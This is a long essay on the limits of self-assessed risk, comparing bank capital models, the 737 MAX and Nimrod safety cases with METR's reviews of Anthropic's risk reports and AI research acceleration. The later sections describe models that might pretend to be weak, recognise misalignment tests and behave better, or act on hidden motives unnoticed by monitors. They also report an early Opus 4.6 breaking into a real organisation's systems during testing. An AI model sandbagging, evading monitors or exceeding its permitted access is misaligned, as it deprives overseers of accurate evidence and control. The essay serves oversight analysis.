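Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar pattern in the United States, where banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. They studied large loans that several banks had made jointly. Each bank reports its own estimate of the borrower's default risk to regulators, so the estimates can be compared directly. The sample covered fifteen banks and 14,870 loans from 2010 to 2013. The default probabilities reported by a bank with little capital and one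 with plenty could differ by a full percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by 33%.

Plosser and Santos tested whether banks with little capital gave lower risk estimates because they were less cautious and saw less risk everywhere. The relationship between low capital and low estimates remained when they compared each bank with itself over time. Weakly capitalised banks' estimates also explained the interest rates they set as lead lenders less well than other banks' estimates explained theirs, which suggests that the low estimates did not reflect sincere optimism. The bias was concentrated in loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less.

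This method could be useful for AI if several teams estimated the same risk from the same model and only one stood to gain from a low estimate. The comparison would not show who was right, but if the team with a stake consistently gave lower estimates than the others, an overseer would know to distrust its estimates.

### Trading losses and the limits of backtesting

Regulators have the best evidence about banks' trading risks, because a bank learns its profit or loss every day. Banks report a figure called value at risk, which at the 99% level is a loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Supervisors count the days on which losses exceed it, a check called backtesting. A bank with up to four breaches in a year is in the green zone. Five to nine breaches put it in the yellow zone and ten or more in the red zone, and its capital requirement rises with the number.

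*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examined 497 quarterly reports from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. If a bank's risk estimate is accurate, its daily trading losses should exceed that estimate about 0.63 times a quarter. The banks averaged 0.09 such breaches a quarter before the financial crisis and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. The average over the whole period was 0.54, so anyone who looked only at that figure would have thought the banks' models were working well.

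Breaches were also more frequent after a bank's finances weakened. A one-standard-deviation fall in equity, the owners' stake in the bank, led to 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter, an increase of about twice the sample average. The comparison allows for market-wide shocks and lasting differences between banks. The effect was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when supervisors most need accurate figures.

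Weak banks may simply have had bad models in bad times. To test this, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the line between the green and yellow zones. A model is unlikely to get much worse between the fourth breach and the fifth, but the bank's incentive changes sharply, because a bank in the yellow zone has already incurred much of the penalty for being caught. Banks just over the line had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just under it.

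Backtesting is also a weak check on any single bank. If a bank understates its risk so that losses exceed its figure on two days in a hundred instead of one, it can expect five breaches in a 250-day year. Assuming the days are independent, it still has about a 44% chance of having four or fewer, which would leave it in the green zone. A bank that estimates its risk accurately has about an 11% chance of falling outside that zone. Even this weak check relies on an event that should happen two or three times a year, so nothing comparable is possible for an AI developer's estimate of the risk of a catastrophe.

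### The end of operational-risk models

Basel II also let banks model operational risk, which covers losses from events such as fraud, lawsuits and failed computer systems. In 2011, for example, the trader Kweku Adoboli cost UBS about $2.2 billion. Banks had to hold enough capital to cover a year's operational losses with 99.9% confidence, so they had to estimate the annual loss they would exceed only once in a thousand years. Most had no more than a decade or so of good records.

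A simple calculation shows how little such records settle. Suppose a bank has had ten losses of over €1 million each year for ten years, and assumes that the number of losses above any larger size *x*, in millions, falls in proportion to *x* raised to a power −*a*. To find the single loss it would exceed once in a thousand years, it solves:

10 × *x*⁻ᵃ = 0.001

*x* = 10,000^(1/*a*)

If the bank estimates from its hundred losses that *a* is 1.5, the answer is about €460 million. But with only a hundred losses, that estimate could be off by about 0.3 in either direction. At 1.8 the answer is about €170 million, and at 1.2 it is about €2.2 billion. Two honest banks with the same records could therefore hold very different amounts of capital, and a bank that wanted a low number could choose one consistent with its data.

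In 2016 the Basel Committee proposed abolishing these models, because they were too complex and varied so much between banks that their results could not be compared. Its final reforms in December 2017 replaced them with a standard calculation based mainly on a bank's income, with an adjustment for its losses over the previous ten years. A bank with excellent controls may have to hold nearly as much capital as a careless bank of the same size, and nobody claims that the result is a good estimate of a once-in-a-thousand-year loss. Regulators still preferred this rough calculation because banks could not influence it much, and nobody could check the precise figures that the banks' own models produced.

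Operational risk is the banking example closest to catastrophic AI risk, because the losses that matter are rare, have many causes and often arise from human behaviour. But a bank's income is a tolerable guide to how much it could lose, and an overseer of AI has no equally simple substitute for the developer's estimate. The overseer could use computing power, but a developer could greatly reduce the real risk without using less of it.

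### The output floor and the case for models

The Committee kept banks' models for ordinary loans but limited how far they could lower capital requirements. Under the output floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5% of what the standard weights would give, so even very optimistic models can reduce its requirement by no more than 27.5%. If the standard weights give a bank €100 billion and its models give €60 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion, which raises its minimum capital from €4.8 billion to €5.8 billion. The European Union is phasing the floor in and is due to reach the full 72.5% in 2030. In the United States the rules are still changing, and a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that federal agencies proposed new capital requirements for banks of all sizes on 19 March 2026.

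Defenders of internal models say the alternative is worse, because a bank that has to hold the same capital against safe and risky loans has a reason to make the risky ones. This was the original objection to the 1988 rules, and a floor partly brings the problem back for a bank with unusually safe loans. Defenders also argue that different results are not proof of manipulation, since banks lend to different borrowers. In a 2013 comparison, the Basel Committee attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in credit-risk weights to real differences in the banks' assets. That argument does not account for the findings of Behn and colleagues or Plosser and Santos, who compared estimates for the same borrower.

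A better reply is that supervisors can fix bad models by inspecting them more thoroughly. The European Central Bank spent several years doing this and had completed 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks by 2021. Its corrections raised the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12%. This supports both sides, because the inspections worked but supervisors had already approved many of the models that needed correcting. The work also required a public authority with large teams and legal powers, and it dealt with a kind of risk for which plenty of data exist.

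### Boeing's assessment of the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new aircraft design before American airlines can fly it, and for decades it has let manufacturers' employees do part of the work. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, a unit of about 1,500 Boeing employees could determine on the FAA's behalf that parts of a design met the rules. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. According to the US Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first kept 59 of the project's 87 certification plans for itself. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 to Boeing.

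The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make the software force the nose down in normal flight.

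Aircraft designers rate each possible failure by its worst credible effect, and the rating determines how rare the failure has to be:

| Rating | Effect | Maximum frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Major | More work for the crew and a smaller safety margin | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too stretched to cope reliably | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
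| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft or many deaths | 1 in a billion flight hours, and no single failure may cause it |

Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". If it had chosen "catastrophic", the rules would have prohibited a design in which one faulty sensor could trigger that activation. The rating therefore mattered more than any of the later calculations, even if those were correct.

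The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the movement as a familiar kind of failure and correct it within about four seconds. In a simulator session in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and described the result as catastrophic. The US House transportation committee's investigation, published in September 2020, found that Boeing did not tell the FAA about this. The National Transportation Safety Board also found that Boeing had tested how pilots reacted when MCAS moved the aircraft's tail, but had not simulated the faulty sensor that would set it off. In the real failure, the same sensor also triggered several false warnings, which the crew had to deal with while the nose kept dropping.

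Boeing also expanded MCAS late in development. The system could originally move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees, and only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but did not change its hazard rating. A panel of aviation regulators from ten jurisdictions later concluded that the certification documents did not present MCAS as a single complete function, and that the FAA did not understand it well enough to judge whether Boeing's assessment was adequate. In a January 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training group about the change.

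On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA told pilots how to respond to the failure but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In December, the FAA's own analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. This independent estimate contradicted Boeing's original assessment, but the FAA judged that the instructions to pilots would be enough for the time being. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the MAX.

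### Reforms after the 737 MAX

When the FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, MCAS compared both sensors, activated only once each time the nose rose too far, and could no longer overpower the pilot. Pilots had to train for the failure in a simulator. The following month, Congress changed the certification process. The FAA now has to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and it has to review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates work on new critical features. Manufacturers must also disclose more about safety-critical systems, and the law penalises managers who pressure the employees doing the FAA's work. In a 2016 internal survey at Boeing, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

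After the reforms, an expert panel set up by Congress reported in February 2024 that Boeing's arrangements still left room for retaliation against these employees. The month before, part of the fuselage had blown out of a new MAX in flight, though the cause was missing bolts, a manufacturing fault. The FAA has adjusted how much it delegates as its confidence in Boeing has changed. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and in September 2025 it began letting the company do so again every other week.

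The FAA's main mistake was to let others check a conclusion without examining the assumption behind it. AI developers also make assumptions about how people will respond. The last step in Anthropic's argument about monitoring is that staff would probably act in time after a monitor flagged a problem. An overseer could test this by planting a realistic incident amid the usual false alarms and timing the response.

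This kind of error is easier to find in aviation than in AI. Engineers agree on what counts as a catastrophic failure, and a simulator test with a few ordinary pilots could have shown that four seconds was too little time to respond. After two crashes, investigators knew which sensor had failed and what MCAS had done. An AI developer's mistake about a capable model might not leave such clear evidence, and even one catastrophic accident would be too many.

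### The Nimrod safety case

The regulator in the Boeing case had too little information. With the Nimrod, a British maritime patrol aircraft, the military and its independent adviser could have found the problem in documents they already had.

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the independent inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009), and he later described the case in two speeches. The first, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), traced the danger to design changes from the 1960s onwards, which had left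 fuel close to pipes at 400 degrees.

British regulations had required safety cases for military aircraft since September 2002. BAE Systems, successor to the original manufacturer, prepared the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, the Ministry of Defence's own Nimrod team completed the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work ran from 2001 to 2005. Haddon-Cave (2017) says in his second speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that it cost several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, helped draw up the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

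BAE Systems handed over its work unfinished. It had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the Review's summary as reproduced on Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The fatal hazard, H73, a catastrophic fire around the hot pipes, was on the list but was both open and unclassified, so nobody had assessed it properly. An adviser who knew nothing about fuel systems could have seen that the work was incomplete by counting the open entries.

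The Nimrod Review found that QinetiQ's representatives agreed to BAE Systems' work without having read the reports, and asked no searching questions at the meeting where the ministry accepted them. It also concluded that BAE Systems had chosen not to tell that meeting how many hazards were still open. The Review gave BAE Systems "substantial responsibility" for the failure of the safety case and QinetiQ a share, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. BAE Systems responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", as the centre reports in *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*, but uncertainty about the cause would not explain the unfinished assessments.

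Everyone involved had much the same reason for not looking harder. The Nimrod had flown for 30 years, so they believed it was "safe anyway" (the Review, quoted in Bruxelles2, 2009), and the safety case became paperwork to support what they already believed. But thirty years without a given failure imply only a 75% chance of ten more (30 ÷ 40), by Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a system about which an observer knows nothing else. The aircraft was also ageing, and the military was using it more heavily. In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which the Review considered should have been a wake-up call.

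### What the Review changed

Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) made 84 recommendations, and the ministry accepted 80. In a statement that December, he particularly welcomed a new independent airworthiness authority. He also wanted the military to write its own safety cases, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and to call them "risk cases". Authors who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is. Describing the risks instead makes them start with what could go wrong. Anthropic already calls its document a Risk Report, though most of its numbered claims are still that a particular risk is low.

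Many of these problems were already known when work on the Nimrod safety case began in 2001. That year, an official inquiry held after the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London published its report. Witnesses had told the inquiry that auditors were following paper trails instead of checking what happened on the railway, and that they seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable", because a good one makes people think through risks in an orderly way. In his view, outsourcing the writing is dangerous when the customer also stops thinking about the subject. He lists other faults in safety cases that are also worth looking for in AI risk reports, such as excessive length, equal attention to trivial and catastrophic hazards, and diagrams so elaborate that they discourage questions. He also cites the safety engineer Tim Kelly,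 who points out that a safety case needs one person skilled at building the argument and another skilled at attacking it, and that the second is often missing.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. AI developers mostly write their own reports, with help from the people who build and run the models, so they avoid the outsourcing that weakened the Nimrod case. But the RAF's own crews were the people in danger, whereas most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm have no part in writing the developer's assessment. The Nimrod hazard was also much simpler than most threats from AI, since any competent engineer who saw a fuel coupling next to a very hot pipe would have understood the danger. If an independent adviser can miss that, an independent adviser's signature on an AI risk report gives little assurance unless readers know what the adviser examined.

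### Aviation's long-run record

These cases attract attention because they went wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often delegation fails. Aviation as a whole is good evidence that it can work. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the risk of death for airline passengers worldwide fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes. The FAA delegated part of its certification work to manufacturers throughout that time.

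Delegation may not have caused the improvement, since engines, navigation and pilot training all got better over the same years. But the record shows that an industry can become extremely safe while its regulator leaves much of the detailed work to companies. It would be hard to argue that the FAA should have done everything itself, since it would have needed thousands more engineers, most of whom would have had to learn the designs from Boeing.

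Other safeguards have supported delegation in aviation. Independent investigators examine serious accidents and publish their findings, and airlines and pilots report many smaller problems. Other countries' regulators can refuse to accept an American certificate, as several did in effect when they grounded the MAX before the FAA did. Manufacturers also lose a lot of money when their aircraft crash. The MAX crashes and grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion. This hurt the company badly, but it could pay, whereas the damage from an AI catastrophe would exceed what the developer could pay.

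Public authorities also do much of the auditing themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, mostly in the United States, and found that public bodies in aviation are heavily involved in designing audits, collecting evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under the supervision of public bodies. Governments tended to be more involved where outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, companies' claims were expensive to verify and the information was sensitive.

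Advanced AI has all four features, so Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. They would leave more of the work on company governance and security to private auditors under public oversight. Their study did not measure whether any of the nine regimes prevents accidents. The researchers assume that a regime works better when its auditors suit the risks. That is plausible, but the FAA was one of the most heavily involved public bodies they compared, and it still approved the MAX.

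## What have outside reviewers found in AI developers' risk reports?

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR reviewed five of Anthropic's risk reports or report chapters. It agreed each time that the risk was low or very low, but it often found significant weaknesses in Anthropic's reasons for that conclusion. Outside reviewers of AI developers' risk reports have been far more careful than the independent adviser on the Nimrod, which approved a safety case that its representatives had not read.

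### The pilot review

Anthropic wrote its first report of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as practice for obligations it might later take on under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and concluded that the risk of these models sabotaging the company's work in ways that lead to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published it on 28 October 2025, along with an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

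METR saw much more than the public. Anthropic gave it the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from tests for misalignment, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. METR also listed the assumptions the argument depended on and asked Anthropic to confirm them. It asked how Anthropic had checked how accurate its monitors were, whether training might have made the model's written reasoning less useful for monitoring, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR could publish its list of assumptions but not Anthropic's answers.

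METR graded each claim on its reasoning and its evidence. "Sufficient" meant that any problems were minor. "Non-critical" meant at least one significant problem that did not significantly affect Anthropic's main conclusion, and "critical" meant a problem severe enough to make METR disagree with that conclusion. No claim received a "critical" grade. METR agreed with Anthropic about all nine pathways to sabotage in the report, but only mostly agreed with two of its three general claims: that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

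Anthropic had argued that a model unable to hide complex reasoning would leave signs of any bad intentions. METR's main objection was that a model might not need to reason in writing about a simple goal, so Opus 4 could in theory act on misaligned "instinct" without this being obvious in Anthropic's tests. METR thought this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and the limited abilities of Opus 4, so the objection only slightly reduced its confidence.

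METR also challenged some smaller steps in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had cited how easily people could trick Opus 4 into breaking its rules as evidence that the model could not carry out complex plans, but METR thought this was barely evidence. Anthropic had also argued that a model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because people give stronger models more to do. METR pointed out that a patient model might prefer to mislead researchers until a better opportunity arose.

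METR had no significant criticism of the claim that low risk on the nine pathways meant low risk overall. The nine pathways were essentially the eight in the August 2026 report plus leaks that harm the developer, so they had the same gap that the break-ins of 2026 later exposed. METR did not identify this gap as a significant problem, even though it had better access than almost any other outsider. The break-ins were not catastrophes and do not show that METR's verdict was wrong.

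The report and the review both went through several rounds of revision. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published one lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Anthropic had fixed some of the problems in its report and resolved others in conversation. The revisions improved the report but made it harder for readers to judge how good Anthropic's work is before an outsider corrects it.

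Anthropic also asked METR to judge its redactions. METR considered what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were good, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing material affected any disagreement. METR found the redactions small and reasonable. The removed material included an estimate, important to METR's assessment, of how much more computing had gone into training Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared this estimate with METR.

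### The reviews of early 2026

METR published two versions of each of its next reviews. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines the report on Claude Opus 4.6 that METR received on 11 February, and a companion review covers the revision Anthropic sent on 3 March. METR advises readers to use the February version, which shows the argument before Anthropic responded to criticism.

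METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. Its main concern was that Anthropic's tests for misalignment might not be sensitive enough, because the model could recognise them and behave better than usual. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It considered several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

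Neither METR nor Anthropic knew at the time that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a real organisation's systems in January, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company discovered this in August. METR's remark about public use was still correct, because the break-in happened in testing, but a reviewer relying partly on a model's clean record would want to know about it.

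Collecting transcripts to share with METR led Anthropic to find the January break-in, without METR having to analyse anything. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts in July, but had missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Until then the earliest known break-in was from April, and Anthropic had failed to notice the January one for about seven months. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

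In May, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of how staff used the models. METR thought the survey showed little because it had too few respondents, answer options that were too coarse and badly framed questions. METR's own research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in a small survey.

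A more fundamental problem was that Anthropic had focused on full automation of AI research. METR pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate this research well before it could do all of it, and that this could contribute to the same danger. In November, METR reported evidence of such an acceleration at Anthropic.

METR said that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in question, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed the changes Anthropic then planned to make to the section. The section relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and survey results that Anthropic had only summarised. METR had seen some of this material but did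 not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out, so readers had less assurance about omissions than with the pilot report.

### The reviews of the August report

METR's review of the misalignment chapter was much more limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work relatively lightweight and say they used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could therefore check whether the argument followed from the facts in the report, but had no other evidence to check those facts against. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and after its comments the reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions. Mowshowitz sums up METR's position as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low.

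METR had far more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It saw a private version of the report and a large amount of other internal data, though Anthropic could redact anything in the review that was not already public. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already. METR also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

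This disagreement matters more in practice than most of the others, because a company that wrongly believes it has not reached a threshold may delay the actions it has promised, even if the immediate risk is low.

| Review | What METR saw | Verdict | Main disagreement | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Unredacted drafts, internal documents, staff interviews | Agrees that risk is very low | A model might have simple bad motives without writing them down | Issues fell from 23 to 12 during revision |
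| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Unredacted report and other internal material | Agrees that risk is very low | The model may recognise tests for misalignment | Anthropic revised the report, and METR reviewed both versions |
| February chapter on automated research, May 2026 | Report and some internal material | Agrees that risk is very low, but finds the evidence inadequate | The staff survey was weak, and Anthropic overlooked partial automation | Anthropic planned revisions, which METR also reviewed |
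| August chapter on misalignment, 20 October 2026 | Internal report only; Anthropic could veto or redact the review | Affirms that risk is low, in Mowshowitz's summary | Methodology | METR made minor changes to its wording |
| August chapter on automated research, 5 November 2026 | Private report and extensive internal data; Anthropic could redact the review | Agrees that risk was low | The models may have crossed the early-warning threshold | Anthropic promised its own analysis |

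Neither of METR's reviews of the August report covers the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. That chapter describes the clearest known failure of a safeguard, in which Anthropic did not screen contractor conversations. The report also includes a section in which Claude reviews Anthropic's misalignment assessment. This may catch mistakes in reasoning, but it is not an independent review, because the assessment is about whether Claude models are safe.

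METR's reviews of the August report also came late, 67 and 83 days after Anthropic released it. By the time the second review came out, Anthropic had finished training two more internal models, Models 3 and 4, that the report did not cover.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

A reviewer can reasonably reject an argument but accept its conclusion, as a financial auditor can after making an independent estimate. METR did this in May, when it used its own tests of Opus 4.6 to support a conclusion that Anthropic's survey could not support.

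An overseer can use that verdict as evidence about Opus 4.6, but not as evidence that Anthropic's method works. Suppose 98 out of every 100 models at today's level of ability pose little catastrophic risk, and a developer's method rates every model "low". The method is useless, but it is right about 98 of the models, and a careful reviewer with good independent evidence would agree with it on those 98. A series of agreements therefore does not show that the developer would notice a dangerous model.

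METR's criticisms are mostly about whether Anthropic's methods are sensitive enough to detect a problem. METR doubted that the tests would reveal simple bad motives, that they would work on a model that recognised it was being tested, and that a staff survey would register a large acceleration in research. All of these weaknesses would matter much more for a dangerous model than for a safe one.

The evidence that METR used instead also has limits. Weeks of public use without a major incident can rule out common failures but are only weak evidence against rare ones, as the rule of three shows. This evidence also comes too late to inform the decision to release the model. A model that the developer uses only internally, such as Model 2 in the August report, has no record of public use. METR's confidence in Opus 4 also rested partly on that model's limited abilities, and later models are more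 capable.

METR's grading scale can also make a review look more favourable than it is. Under the pilot review's definitions, a "significant" issue is one that METR does not think affects the main conclusion. A report could therefore have a dozen significant issues that together leave its conclusion with little support, yet have no critical ones. METR avoided this problem in its overall assessments by describing how much confidence it had lost. An overseer should read those assessments before counting the grades.

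### How much had AI accelerated Anthropic's research?

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. In the system card, the technical document that accompanies a model, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic did not think that AI had yet produced a sustained doubling. Six weeks later, METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what Anthropic and METR measured.

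METR reached its figure after working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. One of its main measures was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but stressed that this share was very uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

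Anthropic had also given a figure of 1.7 in the system card for another model, Haiku 5.5. METR says its figure is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. These were Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The estimates of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 all fall within METR's confidence interval, so they hardly conflict.

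Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold depends on how one reads the rule. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the rule requires that Anthropic observe or expect a doubling and that AI automation be a plausible cause. On that reading, AI does not have to cause all of the doubling.

A stricter reader might require AI to double the pace by itself. If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, then:

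pace due to AI alone = 1 + 0.8 × (overall pace − 1)

| Overall pace compared with before | Pace due to AI alone |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 |
| 2.25 | 2.00 |
| 3.0 | 2.60 |

METR measured overall progress at 1.9 times its old pace. AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level, and would have doubled it only if overall progress had reached 2.25 times. Anthropic and METR could therefore both be right when Anthropic said that AI had not doubled the pace of progress and METR said that progress was nearly twice as fast, mainly because of AI.

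The measured acceleration also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but Anthropic's rule refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a fair baseline were 10% higher, the measured acceleration would fall from 1.9 to about 1.7. The index also measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress in other kinds of work.

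Because the rule uses the word "expect", Anthropic cannot easily argue that it should wait until the doubling is beyond doubt if it expects the acceleration to continue. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and is not confident in this conclusion. Anthropic said in the prospectus for its planned share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra believes Anthropic has already met it, but did not take part in METR's assessment or see the unredacted report.

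Other measures of acceleration at Anthropic give much larger numbers. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence. Employees answered with little thought, and completing individual tasks faster need not speed up the company's progress by the same factor. Anthropic also reported that staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming the new code was as good as the old. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

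Outsiders without internal data have also questioned such figures. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that AI was very unlikely to have been worth as much to Anthropic as having its staff do everything four times as fast. An overseer told that AI has sped up a developer's research by some factor therefore needs to ask whether the number describes code, a person's output or the progress of the developer's models, which is what Anthropic's threshold concerns.

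### What Anthropic redacted

METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. Whether progress could accelerate further is probably the assessment's most important question about the future, and readers cannot check METR's reasons for thinking it could. Much of the redacted evidence was also open to several interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it.

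METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had used its redaction powers and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least tell which conclusions require the most trust in METR. METR acknowledges that these conclusions require more trust than it would like.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what was driving the acceleration would harm Anthropic commercially and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He said METR had complete independence to form its conclusions, and that many of them matched his own. He promised that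 Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood relative to its Responsible Scaling Policy.

McCandlish's argument is strong for research techniques but weaker for estimates of how fast Anthropic is moving, because a competitor can do less with an estimate than with a technique. METR says the redactions also limited how it could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration. An outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic withheld those details for safety, for commercial reasons or for both, because the same redaction would serve either purpose.

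There are still good reasons to take METR's result seriously. By Mowshowitz's account, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed. Internal access also let METR include unreleased models, which made the case for a sustained acceleration much stronger. From Anthropic's public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single large step and that the underlying rate of progress had not changed.

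In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one sceptic complains that the report "is missing too much", and Cotra calls for much more and better concrete evidence. McCandlish's promised analysis will not resolve this complaint if it contains only Anthropic's summary of the same data.

### Reviews of other developers

METR's Frontier Risk Report on four developers, published on 19 May 2026, started from a threat that METR had chosen, not from a developer's document. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had described the plan. METR would periodically assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company, rather than judge one model at a time, and combine the results into a picture of the whole industry. It planned to use real-world evidence, tests of the most advanced models and information requested from the companies.

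This approach gives developers less control over a review's subject and publication. secureainow, which wants Congress to require such assessments, says in the advocacy newsletter *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* that the companies did not have approval rights over the final report. METR states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where it notes otherwise. In its later work on acceleration, METR had deeper access to one company, but readers could see far less of the crucial evidence.

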